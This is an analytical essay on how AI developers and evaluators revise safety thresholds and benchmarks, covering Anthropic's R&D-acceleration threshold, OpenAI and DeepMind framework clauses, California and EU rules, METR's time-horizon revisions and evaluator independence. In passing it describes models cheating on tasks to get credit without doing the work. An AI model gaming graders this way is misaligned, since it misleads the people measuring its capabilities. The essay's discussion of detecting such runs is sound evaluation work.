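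Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall rate of AI progress would take roughly ten times as much research labour. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. These are rough figures from a very simple model, but if they are anywhere near right, Anthropic would already be far past a threshold of doubled productivity.

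Version 3.4, from July, has the current wording. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires that:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
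- automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling;
- the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to still faster acceleration.

The policy illustrates the doubling with "effective" computing power, which counts gains from both larger computers and more efficient algorithms. If it normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

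The July revision dealt with a case in which AI does a lot of the work but progress doesn't speed up. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year because the easy improvements had run out, and AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress (3 × 3 = 9) now happen in one. Under version 3.4 the threshold isn't met, because ninefold is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that AI may only be offsetting a slowdown, which doesn't indicate a runaway process. That fits the threshold's stated purpose. It also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

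The baseline has changed as well. Version 3.0 compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024, whereas version 3.4 uses the fastest extended period without significant help from AI. If progress sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, that faster pace could become the new baseline, and AI would have to double it.

### "May imminently meet"

By autumn, Anthropic was very close to the danger threshold it had changed in July. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

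METR read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's illustration, that means 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference nobody can measure reliably. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards "not crossed" for July.

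The company's next statements came in the documents for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of these documents. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared in the filing because a company can face legal liability for misleading investors there.

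Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, had concluded on 6 November that Anthropic was already past the threshold. METR had found progress over the previous year to be about twice as fast as in the year before. Whether that meets the policy's test depends on whether the earlier year is the right baseline, which outsiders can't determine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster.

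It isn't clear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report when the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. But Anthropic met the threshold through its pace of progress as a company. The day before the determination, it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it didn't believe the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On a literal reading, the company has crossed the threshold without any of its released models doing so. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

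On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.1 of the company's policy had made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

### Who changes the policy and what the record omits

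Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in the changelog.

The same two people make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the policy. They can therefore deal with an awkward result by interpreting the threshold or by proposing to change it. The trust is the main check on them. It can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it can't veto an amendment to the policy. However, it must approve a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals pose similar risks anyway.

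Anthropic documents its amendments well by the standards of most benchmarks. Old versions stay online, every amendment has a date, and some entries explain the reasoning at length. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes changes to the policy since the previous report, including both revised thresholds.

But the largest changes are the least documented. Versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two overhauls, had no redline in May. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them refers the reader to a blog post. A redline of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, so it would be more useful to have a table showing whether Anthropic had kept, weakened or dropped each old commitment.

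Anthropic's website and changelog sometimes describe the same changes to its safety framework differently. On the website, Anthropic called the changes in version 2.1 minor and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Only the changelog mentions the commitment this replaced, which was to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. For version 3.1, Anthropic wrote on the website that two updates don't "significantly change the substance". In the changelog, it described "some substantive changes" to the AI-research threshold, though it also called them insignificant overall.

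No entry shows how the amendment affected a decision. For the July revision, Anthropic could show whether any existing model was above the old threshold but below the new one by publishing its verdicts on its current models under both wordings, much as a benchmark's maintainers can publish scores from before and after a change of grader. It could also state which test results the board had seen when it approved the change, and whether the trust had objected.

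### Were the commitments weakened?

The criticism of Anthropic has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. One is that it abandoned a promise, which is true. Anthropic replaced a general commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards with plans, public goals and narrow conditions. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that harm was becoming apparent.

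Anthropic's best reply is that the promise had become harmful. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Formally keeping a commitment while planning to break it would also have been worse than changing it. This is a serious argument for changing the policy, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it also had rivals. At that time, Anthropic expected governments to intervene by the time the hardest requirements applied, but they didn't.

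Critics also say that Anthropic moves its thresholds as its models approach them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes the rules as "serious but not literal" and notes that more detailed definitions have replaced simple ones. The timing of the changes in 2024, in May 2025 and twice in 2026 fits this criticism. Yet four months after the July revision, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast. A company trying only to avoid the threshold would probably have waited for a model that clearly qualified.

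Anthropic may have found it easier to admit crossing the threshold because doing so no longer forced it to stop. The February rewrite mattered more than any of the rewordings because it changed the consequences of every threshold. The November pause shows that Anthropic can still hold back models without a binding rule, but it can also end the pause whenever it likes, and outsiders would have no published criterion for objecting.

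### OpenAI's exit clause and Google DeepMind's condition

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

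That version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

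OpenAI responded differently to the competitive problem that Anthropic cited. It kept the requirement and wrote down the conditions for relaxing it, which gives outsiders something to check. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and staying slightly safer than the least careful rival is a weak limit. If several companies had such a clause, one reckless release could lead each of them to relax its requirements a little while truthfully saying that another company was less safe.

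Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Its tests are meant to warn the company before a model reaches one. In the February 2025 version, Google presented its safeguards partly as recommendations for the industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's because it doesn't require a rival to have released anything dangerous, and Google doesn't attach a comparable list of checks to it.

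The two companies also moved in opposite directions on persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model could therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold with a persuasive ability for which OpenAI's framework has no threshold.

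### What the law requires of an amendment

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer materially modifies its framework, it must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model closely.

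SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". The developer first decides whether a change is material, and its framework must describe what triggers an update. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer gets this wrong, but would first have to notice the error. Under such a rule, Anthropic could plausibly have treated version 3.1 as immaterial, because it had already described the changes as insignificant. Yet those changes settled which of two very different thresholds applied. A safer rule would treat any change to a threshold, or to the consequences of crossing one, as material.

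The 30 days also start when the change is made, so a weaker rule can apply for up to a month before the public learns of it. Anthropic's own policy sets a stricter deadline, requiring publication by the date the change takes effect.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must include a changelog with every update to its framework, even an immaterial one, explaining how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. The company must also give the EU's AI Office the updated framework, unredacted, within five business days of confirming it. The public may see less, because the company does not have to publish more than a summary, and has to publish that only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

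None of these rules prohibits a developer from weakening its framework. In California, a company that raises a threshold meets its duty on amendments if it publishes the new text on time and gives an honest reason, even a poor one. The EU Code comes closest to setting a minimum standard. It requires signatories to keep their frameworks at least in line with the state of the art and to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, so the AI Office could challenge a change that didn't meet these requirements. But if all the leading developers relaxed their frameworks together, the state of the art might become less strict too.

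A developer can also change what it does without changing the framework's text, for example if its Responsible Scaling Officer reinterprets an existing threshold. If OpenAI used its clause about rivals, it would be applying the framework as written and could argue that it had modified nothing. Its promise to acknowledge the adjustment publicly would then matter more than the 30-day rule.

The legal duties may not apply to the best-known document, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses the legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. California's SB 53 requires a developer to justify changes to the framework it adopts under the law. If that framework is the compliance document, Anthropic could change the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to justify the change under the law,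 as long as the compliance document stayed the same.

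## Whether criteria may be changed retroactively

When a maintainer corrects an answer key or a company rewrites a threshold, someone has to decide whether to leave results from the old version unchanged, recalculate them or withdraw them. The term "retroactive change" refers to four different acts, and an argument that justifies one may not justify another.

| Act | What stays the same | What changes |
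|---|---|---|
| Re-grading stored outputs | The model's answers | The criteria |
| Re-running old models on a new test | The model, if anyone can still get it | The items, and often the operating conditions |
| Changing criteria after seeing results but before publishing | The model's answers | The criteria, before outsiders have seen any score |
| Reopening a past decision | The model and what people knew at the time | The verdict, and sometimes the criteria or the evidence |

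### When re-grading is fair

Re-grading is the easiest of the four to defend. It uses answers the model has already given, so it works even after a provider has withdrawn the model, and random variation between runs can't affect the comparison.

The objection to applying new criteria retroactively is that the model was responding to the original instructions. If a task asked for a short summary and a new rubric deducts marks for missing sources, re-graded answers would lose marks for leaving out something nobody had requested. Correcting a wrong reference answer doesn't have this problem, because it makes the grading match the instructions the model received. If the instructions have changed, the evaluator needs to run the model again.

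A legitimate re-grade keeps the old and new verdicts for every item, along with the grader version that produced each. It also lists the items inspected for errors, including those the model passed. Item-level verdicts matter because the re-grading command itself can be at fault, as it was in the τ²-bench telecom files.

### METR's Time Horizon 1.1

After test items change, re-running old models is the only way to put them on the same scale as new ones. METR did this in January 2026 for Time Horizon 1.1, which also changed the harness. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, usually because a description was confusing, a grader had errors or a model could easily get credit without doing the work.

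| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks that METR had timed people doing | 6 | 5 |
| Models with an estimate | 33 | 14 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
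| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

Adding long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for 26 of the 31 long tasks, METR had to estimate how long a person would take.

Older models moved down on the new scale and recent ones moved up, which steepened the trend. The gap between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about four doublings on the old scale and almost six on the new one.

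METR described the change in the trend as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter (130.8 ÷ 165.3 = 0.79). The growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so it is 26% higher (165.3 ÷ 130.8 = 1.26). Over a year, the old trend multiplies the time horizon by 4.6 and the new one multiplies it by 6.9. A writer can make the same revision sound small or large by choosing among these figures.

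Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, though the November 2023 GPT-4 estimate falls just below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the intervals, as METR notes, allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 tasks appear in both versions. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the better suite worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated."

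METR gave three main reasons for leaving out 19 models. Some were no longer available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The rest had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend. These are good reasons, but METR didn't say which applied to which model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then about two months old, had no new value in the January table, and none of the three reasons obviously fits it. METR probably hadn't finished evaluating it, since the model was added to the results page five days later. METR could have made this clear by listing each model's old value with either its new value or the reason it didn't have one.

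### The stitched trend

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 have no version 1.1 estimates, so METR computed the trend since 2019 by combining the old estimates for those models with the new estimates for later ones. In the combined trend, time horizons double every 196 days, the same as in the original.

The two trends agree partly because they share their three earliest points, which cover the years with the fewest models. The stitched line also switches from the old suite to the new one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that step reflects both a better model and a different test. Both GPT-4 estimates were lower on the new suite than on the old one. If GPT-3.5's estimate would have been lower too, the stitched line understates the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

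Multiplying the three old values by a constant wouldn't fix this. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven models estimated under both versions and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). The conversion factor therefore depends on how capable the model is. Seven models are too few to estimate this factor precisely, and GPT-2 lies far outside the range they cover. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant factor would take about 31 models estimated under both versions, more than twice as many as METR re-estimated.

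### The modelling error of March 2026

METR turns a model's passes and failures into a time horizon by fitting a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log h − log t)</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon h is the task length at which p is 50%, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β should be the values that make the observed results most likely. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also penalised large values of β (regularisation), which made every curve too shallow.

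A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve reaches 50% near the longest tasks, where there is little data. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, according to a later note by METR. The 131-day doubling time came from the faulty fits, so the correction alone should lengthen it somewhat.

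The note also reports results from other reasonable ways of fitting the curve. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model at the time, had a corrected horizon of just under 12 hours. Replacing its few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes would lower the estimate to nine hours, even though the model would have performed better. This can happen because the curve no longer has to flatten to fit failures on easy tasks. Using only private tasks gave an estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes. The method that best predicted results it hadn't seen used the same slope (β) for every model, and METR had not adopted it.

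METR sensibly corrected the mistake and left the debatable choices alone. Outsiders can agree that an unintended penalty is a mistake, but an evaluator free to switch between defensible curves could change Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5 without making any error.

The change record is weaker than the explanation. In August 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offered both versions of the estimates, along with the code and data. But its entry for 3 March read "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without giving the size or direction of the effect. The page's FAQ still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, roughly the version 1.0 figure.

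### The November update and outside checks

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. In one of the new tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of these evaluations useful.

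Tasks that staff grade by reading, such as designing an evaluation, may be closer to real research, but they make future restatements harder. Anyone can rerun grading code in 2028, but staff who re-read an evaluation design then will have seen two more years of such designs and may judge it differently.

Outside researchers have also re-estimated the horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may help explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much in January, since a small change in performance in that range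 can produce a large change in the horizon.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models' horizons in the same proportion doesn't alter the growth rate. The January revision changed the growth rate because it moved the horizons of weak and strong models in opposite directions.

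### How much forecasting depends on one instrument

Revisions like these matter outside METR because forecasters extend the trend to predict when AI will reach a given level of capability. Starting from a five-hour horizon, the old estimate of the trend since 2023 gives 23 hours after a year, and the new estimate gives 35.

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing that data. The record runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems and 71 substantive measurements. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the measurements (73%), which appear to be two readings for each of 26 systems, at 50% and 80% reliability. These readings share tasks and fitting methods, so an error such as the regularisation mistake affects all of them. Costa writes that they "do not provide 52 independent replications."

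The 73% applies only to the data Costa selected to try to link training compute to capability, not to forecasters' reliance on METR in general. It is harder to discount Costa's finding that only seven systems had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of training compute, and that none of the 35 open-weight models had a horizon. METR had measured some open-weight models under version 1.0, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. A forecaster who switches to the new scale can lose such models from the data.

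METR itself warned in a January note that the AI Futures Project's timelines model is highly sensitive to how quickly the growth in time horizons speeds up, and that there is little data on this (METR, 2026).

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January forecast that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too low. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A forecaster can't tell from a measurement this imprecise whether the trend has accelerated.

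### Changing criteria before publication

If an evaluator changes a criterion before publishing, readers have no old score to compare with the new one. The change can still be justified, because models find shortcuts that nobody anticipated, and a reviewer may not recognise a broken task until several good models fail it in the same way. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and people to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. Without this step, models would get credit for work they didn't do.

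A team may look for faults only where correcting them would help its score. To guard against this, the record should contain the criteria as they stood before the first run, each later change and the reason for it, and the score under both the original and final criteria. For METR's reviews, it would include how many runs the reviewers checked and how many verdicts they changed in each direction.

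Pre-registration supplies the first part of that record. The evaluator deposits a dated plan naming the model builds, items, grader, number of attempts, method of analysis and pass mark. If the test has to be secret, the evaluator can publish only a hash of the plan, then release the plan with the results so that anyone can check it against the hash. For a time horizon, registering the choice of curve would remove the temptation to try several and keep the most convenient.

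But a hash shows only that a plan existed on a certain date, and the evaluator may already have seen results by then. This is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine, because a developer can run a benchmark overnight, register a favourable plan in the morning and run it again. Someone could also publish the hashes of ten plans and reveal only one. The safeguard is a third party who controls access to the test items or the model and logs every run. Registered criteria can also be flawed. If a registered answer key turns out to be wrong, the evaluator should correct it and report the scores from both versions.

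Medicine has dealt with retroactive changes to criteria for decades. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. The registration names the primary outcome, the measure used to judge the treatment. Researchers can edit the entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, keeps every dated version public.

Registration alone didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals had published over six weeks. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and added about five undisclosed new outcomes each. The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials in which it found problems, and the journals published 23 of the letters after a median delay of 99 days.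 Editors and reviewers had all the information needed to find the switches but mostly hadn't compared the papers with the plans. An AI registry would need someone assigned to make that comparison and a publisher willing to print the result.

### Withdrawing a benchmark

Sometimes an evaluator can't repair old scores and should stop using the test. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks that it had helped create in 2024, and urged other developers to stop too. It had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Typically, the tests rejected correct solutions or checked for features that the task description didn't mention. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce the original fixes or other details of some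 tasks, which suggested that those tasks had been in their training data.

Leaked tasks are a better reason to withdraw the benchmark than faulty ones. Maintainers could have dropped the faulty tasks and recalculated every score from stored results. They could not have done the same for leaked tasks, because a stored answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or remembered it. OpenAI also looked for faults only among tasks that its model tended to fail. Removing the faulty ones would have raised scores that leakage had probably raised already, so nobody could calculate corrected scores from the audit.

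Withdrawing a benchmark makes progress harder to follow over time, since the old trend ends and the new benchmark has no history. A developer can also call a test broken because a rival is ahead on it. OpenAI's account of the faults makes it easier to check whether that happened here. A fuller record would list every faulty task, keep the old scores online with a warning, and include results for several models on both the old test and its replacement.

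Epoch AI has kept FrontierMath in use by revising it. The November 2024 set had 180 problems and the February 2025 set had 290, each under a dated name, and Epoch has since revised the hardest tier. With these names, Epoch could list the difference in problems as one possible reason its o3 score was lower than OpenAI's. Dated names prevent readers from mistaking scores on different sets for scores on the same test, but a valid comparison of the sets still requires running the same model on both.

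In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one fails. This is an option between revision and withdrawal. METR's 16-hour warning works a little like this, since METR leaves the number in place and tells readers where to stop trusting it.

### Reopening a past decision

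Reopening a decision to release a model usually implies that someone may have made a mistake, while a score can be restated without accusing anyone. It's therefore important to be clear about whether a review is meant to restate the score or reconsider the release.

| Question | Criteria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision reasonable? | In force at the time | Available at the time |
| Was it correct? | In force at the time | Everything known now |
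| Would the model pass today? | In force now | Everything known now |

METR addressed the second question in November, when it found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the AI-research threshold "at the time". Anthropic had revised that threshold a week before the date under review, so a reviewer using the wrong version might have reached a different verdict.

The case for reopening a decision is strongest when the model is still in use. If new evidence shows that the model is dangerous, the company needs to act even if the original decision was reasonable. The main argument against reopening is hindsight, because a risk looks more obvious once it has materialised. Companies may also write less down if they expect reviewers to hold them to later standards. Conversely, a company can reopen a decision to clear itself by applying a looser threshold to a model that failed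 the old one.

A legitimate review needs the original decision, the exact criteria in force at the time and the evidence the decision-makers had. It should add a new, dated verdict and leave the old one in the file. Anthropic followed part of this practice in 2024, when it listed its lapses under the policy it was replacing.

### Errors, estimates and changes of method

Accountants have settled rules for a similar problem. International Accounting Standard 8 (IAS 8) distinguishes three kinds of change:

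- If a company changes an accounting policy, such as how it values its stock, it recalculates the earlier years it presents as though it had always used the new policy.
- If it changes an estimate, such as how long a machine will last, it uses the new estimate from then on and leaves earlier years alone.
- If it finds a material error in past accounts, it restates them and discloses what was wrong and the amount for each affected line.

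A company may recalculate only partially if full recalculation would be impracticable, but it has to explain why. It can't use hindsight when it recalculates. If it can't tell whether a change is to a policy or an estimate, it treats the change as one to an estimate, which limits how much of the past it can rewrite.

METR's new task suite resembles a change of policy, and its regularisation mistake was an error. Under IAS 8, the one-line entry of 3 March would have had to state the amount of the correction for every model. The comparison with accounting works less well for estimates. If METR had applied its revised human completion times for 26 tasks only to new models, as IAS 8 requires for changes in estimates, it would have put two scales on one chart. Such a break is acceptable in company accounts because each year's figures are also used to settle that year's taxes and dividends. A trend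 in AI capability is useful only for comparison, so evaluators should apply better estimates to old results as well.

### Rules for changing the past

The cases support a few rules. An evaluator who corrects an error should restate every affected result, whether or not the correction is flattering, and keep the old value visible beside the new one. If a result can't be restated, the evaluator should keep it under its old label, as ROSE does with its judge tags, and give the reason. Before retiring a method, the evaluator should measure some models with both the old and new methods, preferably models of very different ability. Anyone who changes a criterion after seeing results should publish the score under both versions. Past decisions should be judged by the criteria in force when they were made.

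The first and last of these rules can conflict. Suppose a company had promised in 2025 to add safeguards to any model with a time horizon above 150 minutes. GPT-5 measured 138 minutes that August and 214 on the January 2026 suite. The newer figure is better for comparing GPT-5 with newer models, but 138 is the right one for deciding whether the company kept its promise in August, because nobody could have complied with a measurement that didn't yet exist. If the company kept using the old figure to decide what to do now, however, it would leave a model without the safeguards its own rule requires.

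The company can avoid both mistakes by keeping two dated entries, but it also has to decide in advance which version of the test its threshold refers to. If the threshold follows the latest version, METR could push a model over it by editing the task list. Naming version 1.0 prevents this but would leave the company relying on a suite that METR has already replaced. A workable compromise is to name the version and require a new decision, within a fixed time, whenever METR publishes another.

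## Establishing who ran an evaluation and who answers for it

Anyone who wants a result explained or corrected has to know whom to ask, and the organisation named on the report may not be able to answer. The pre-election test of chatbots was a nonprofit's project, but Dewey Square Group ran it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an outside firm supplied the environment and Anthropic wrote the prompt.

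### What to establish about an evaluator

| What to record | Why the organisation's name isn't enough |
|---|---|
| The legal entity that signed the contract | One brand can cover a charity and a company, and only a legal entity can be sued |
| The person who answers for the result | Staff leave, and a shared inbox can't explain a judgement somebody made a year ago |
| Who ran the tests | The developer may have run them itself and passed on the outputs |
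| Who graded the answers | It may have been a contractor, the developer's staff or an AI judge that someone had to choose |
| Who paid | Support can come as free computing, model access or donations as well as fees |
| What the contract allows | It may limit which models the evaluator tests, which staff it talks to and what it publishes |
| Who could edit, redact or delay the report | Without this, a reader can't tell whether a missing finding was never made or was removed |

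Knowing who ran an evaluation doesn't establish whether they were independent. A developer's own safety team can prove its identity and still have a strong incentive to report good results. An anonymous outsider may have no such incentive but can't prove it. A digital signature can show that a report came from the holder of a particular key, but not who was paying that person.

### OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath

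Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score on the benchmark, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was funding the work, and their complaints became public in January 2025.

Epoch admitted it had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and it said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders couldn't check.

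Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 to test whether a model did worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. It also promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they started work. When it released a harder tier in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's funding from the start and again withheld some solutions.

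Epoch built the benchmark and was correctly named on it throughout. But readers did not know who had funded it, who owned the questions, or that there was a secrecy clause. Knowing any of these would have changed how they read OpenAI's score.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI systems, has tried to make such disclosures routine. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations, and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

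Section 2.2 requires that the company under evaluation had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose conflicts of interest clearly. The evaluator must report any shares in it that the company or a competitor owns, and whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor.

The checklist also gives evaluators a common format for disclosing the terms they worked under. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research nonprofit Transluce says it plans to use the checklist this way in its coming report on OpenAI.

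AEF-1 prohibits control and mostly relies on disclosure for other ties. Banning those ties outright would exclude much of the available expertise, because few people can evaluate the strongest models and many of those people have worked at an AI company. But disclosure helps only if the checklist includes the right questions.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the question about employment is too narrow because it covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company at the same time. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer from it can truthfully answer "no". By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

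One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November, but METR's checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's source for this is METR's own disclosures page. Readers could find out about the job talks only because METR volunteered more than the checklist question required.

Section 2.2 also doesn't prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, or the reverse, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds its stake or has any control.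 American heart-disease guidelines have a stricter rule. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be gentle, which AEF-1 can't address.

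People involved in the Forum had already pointed to AEF-1 in response to an earlier post, from 28 November, in which Bak-Coleman described the industry ties of the Forum's members. That is a fair response to a claim that the Forum has no rules, but it doesn't address the gaps Bak-Coleman then found in them. A better defence is that the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts could cover a pending job offer, even though no question mentions one. In practice, though, people tend to disclose only what a form asks about.

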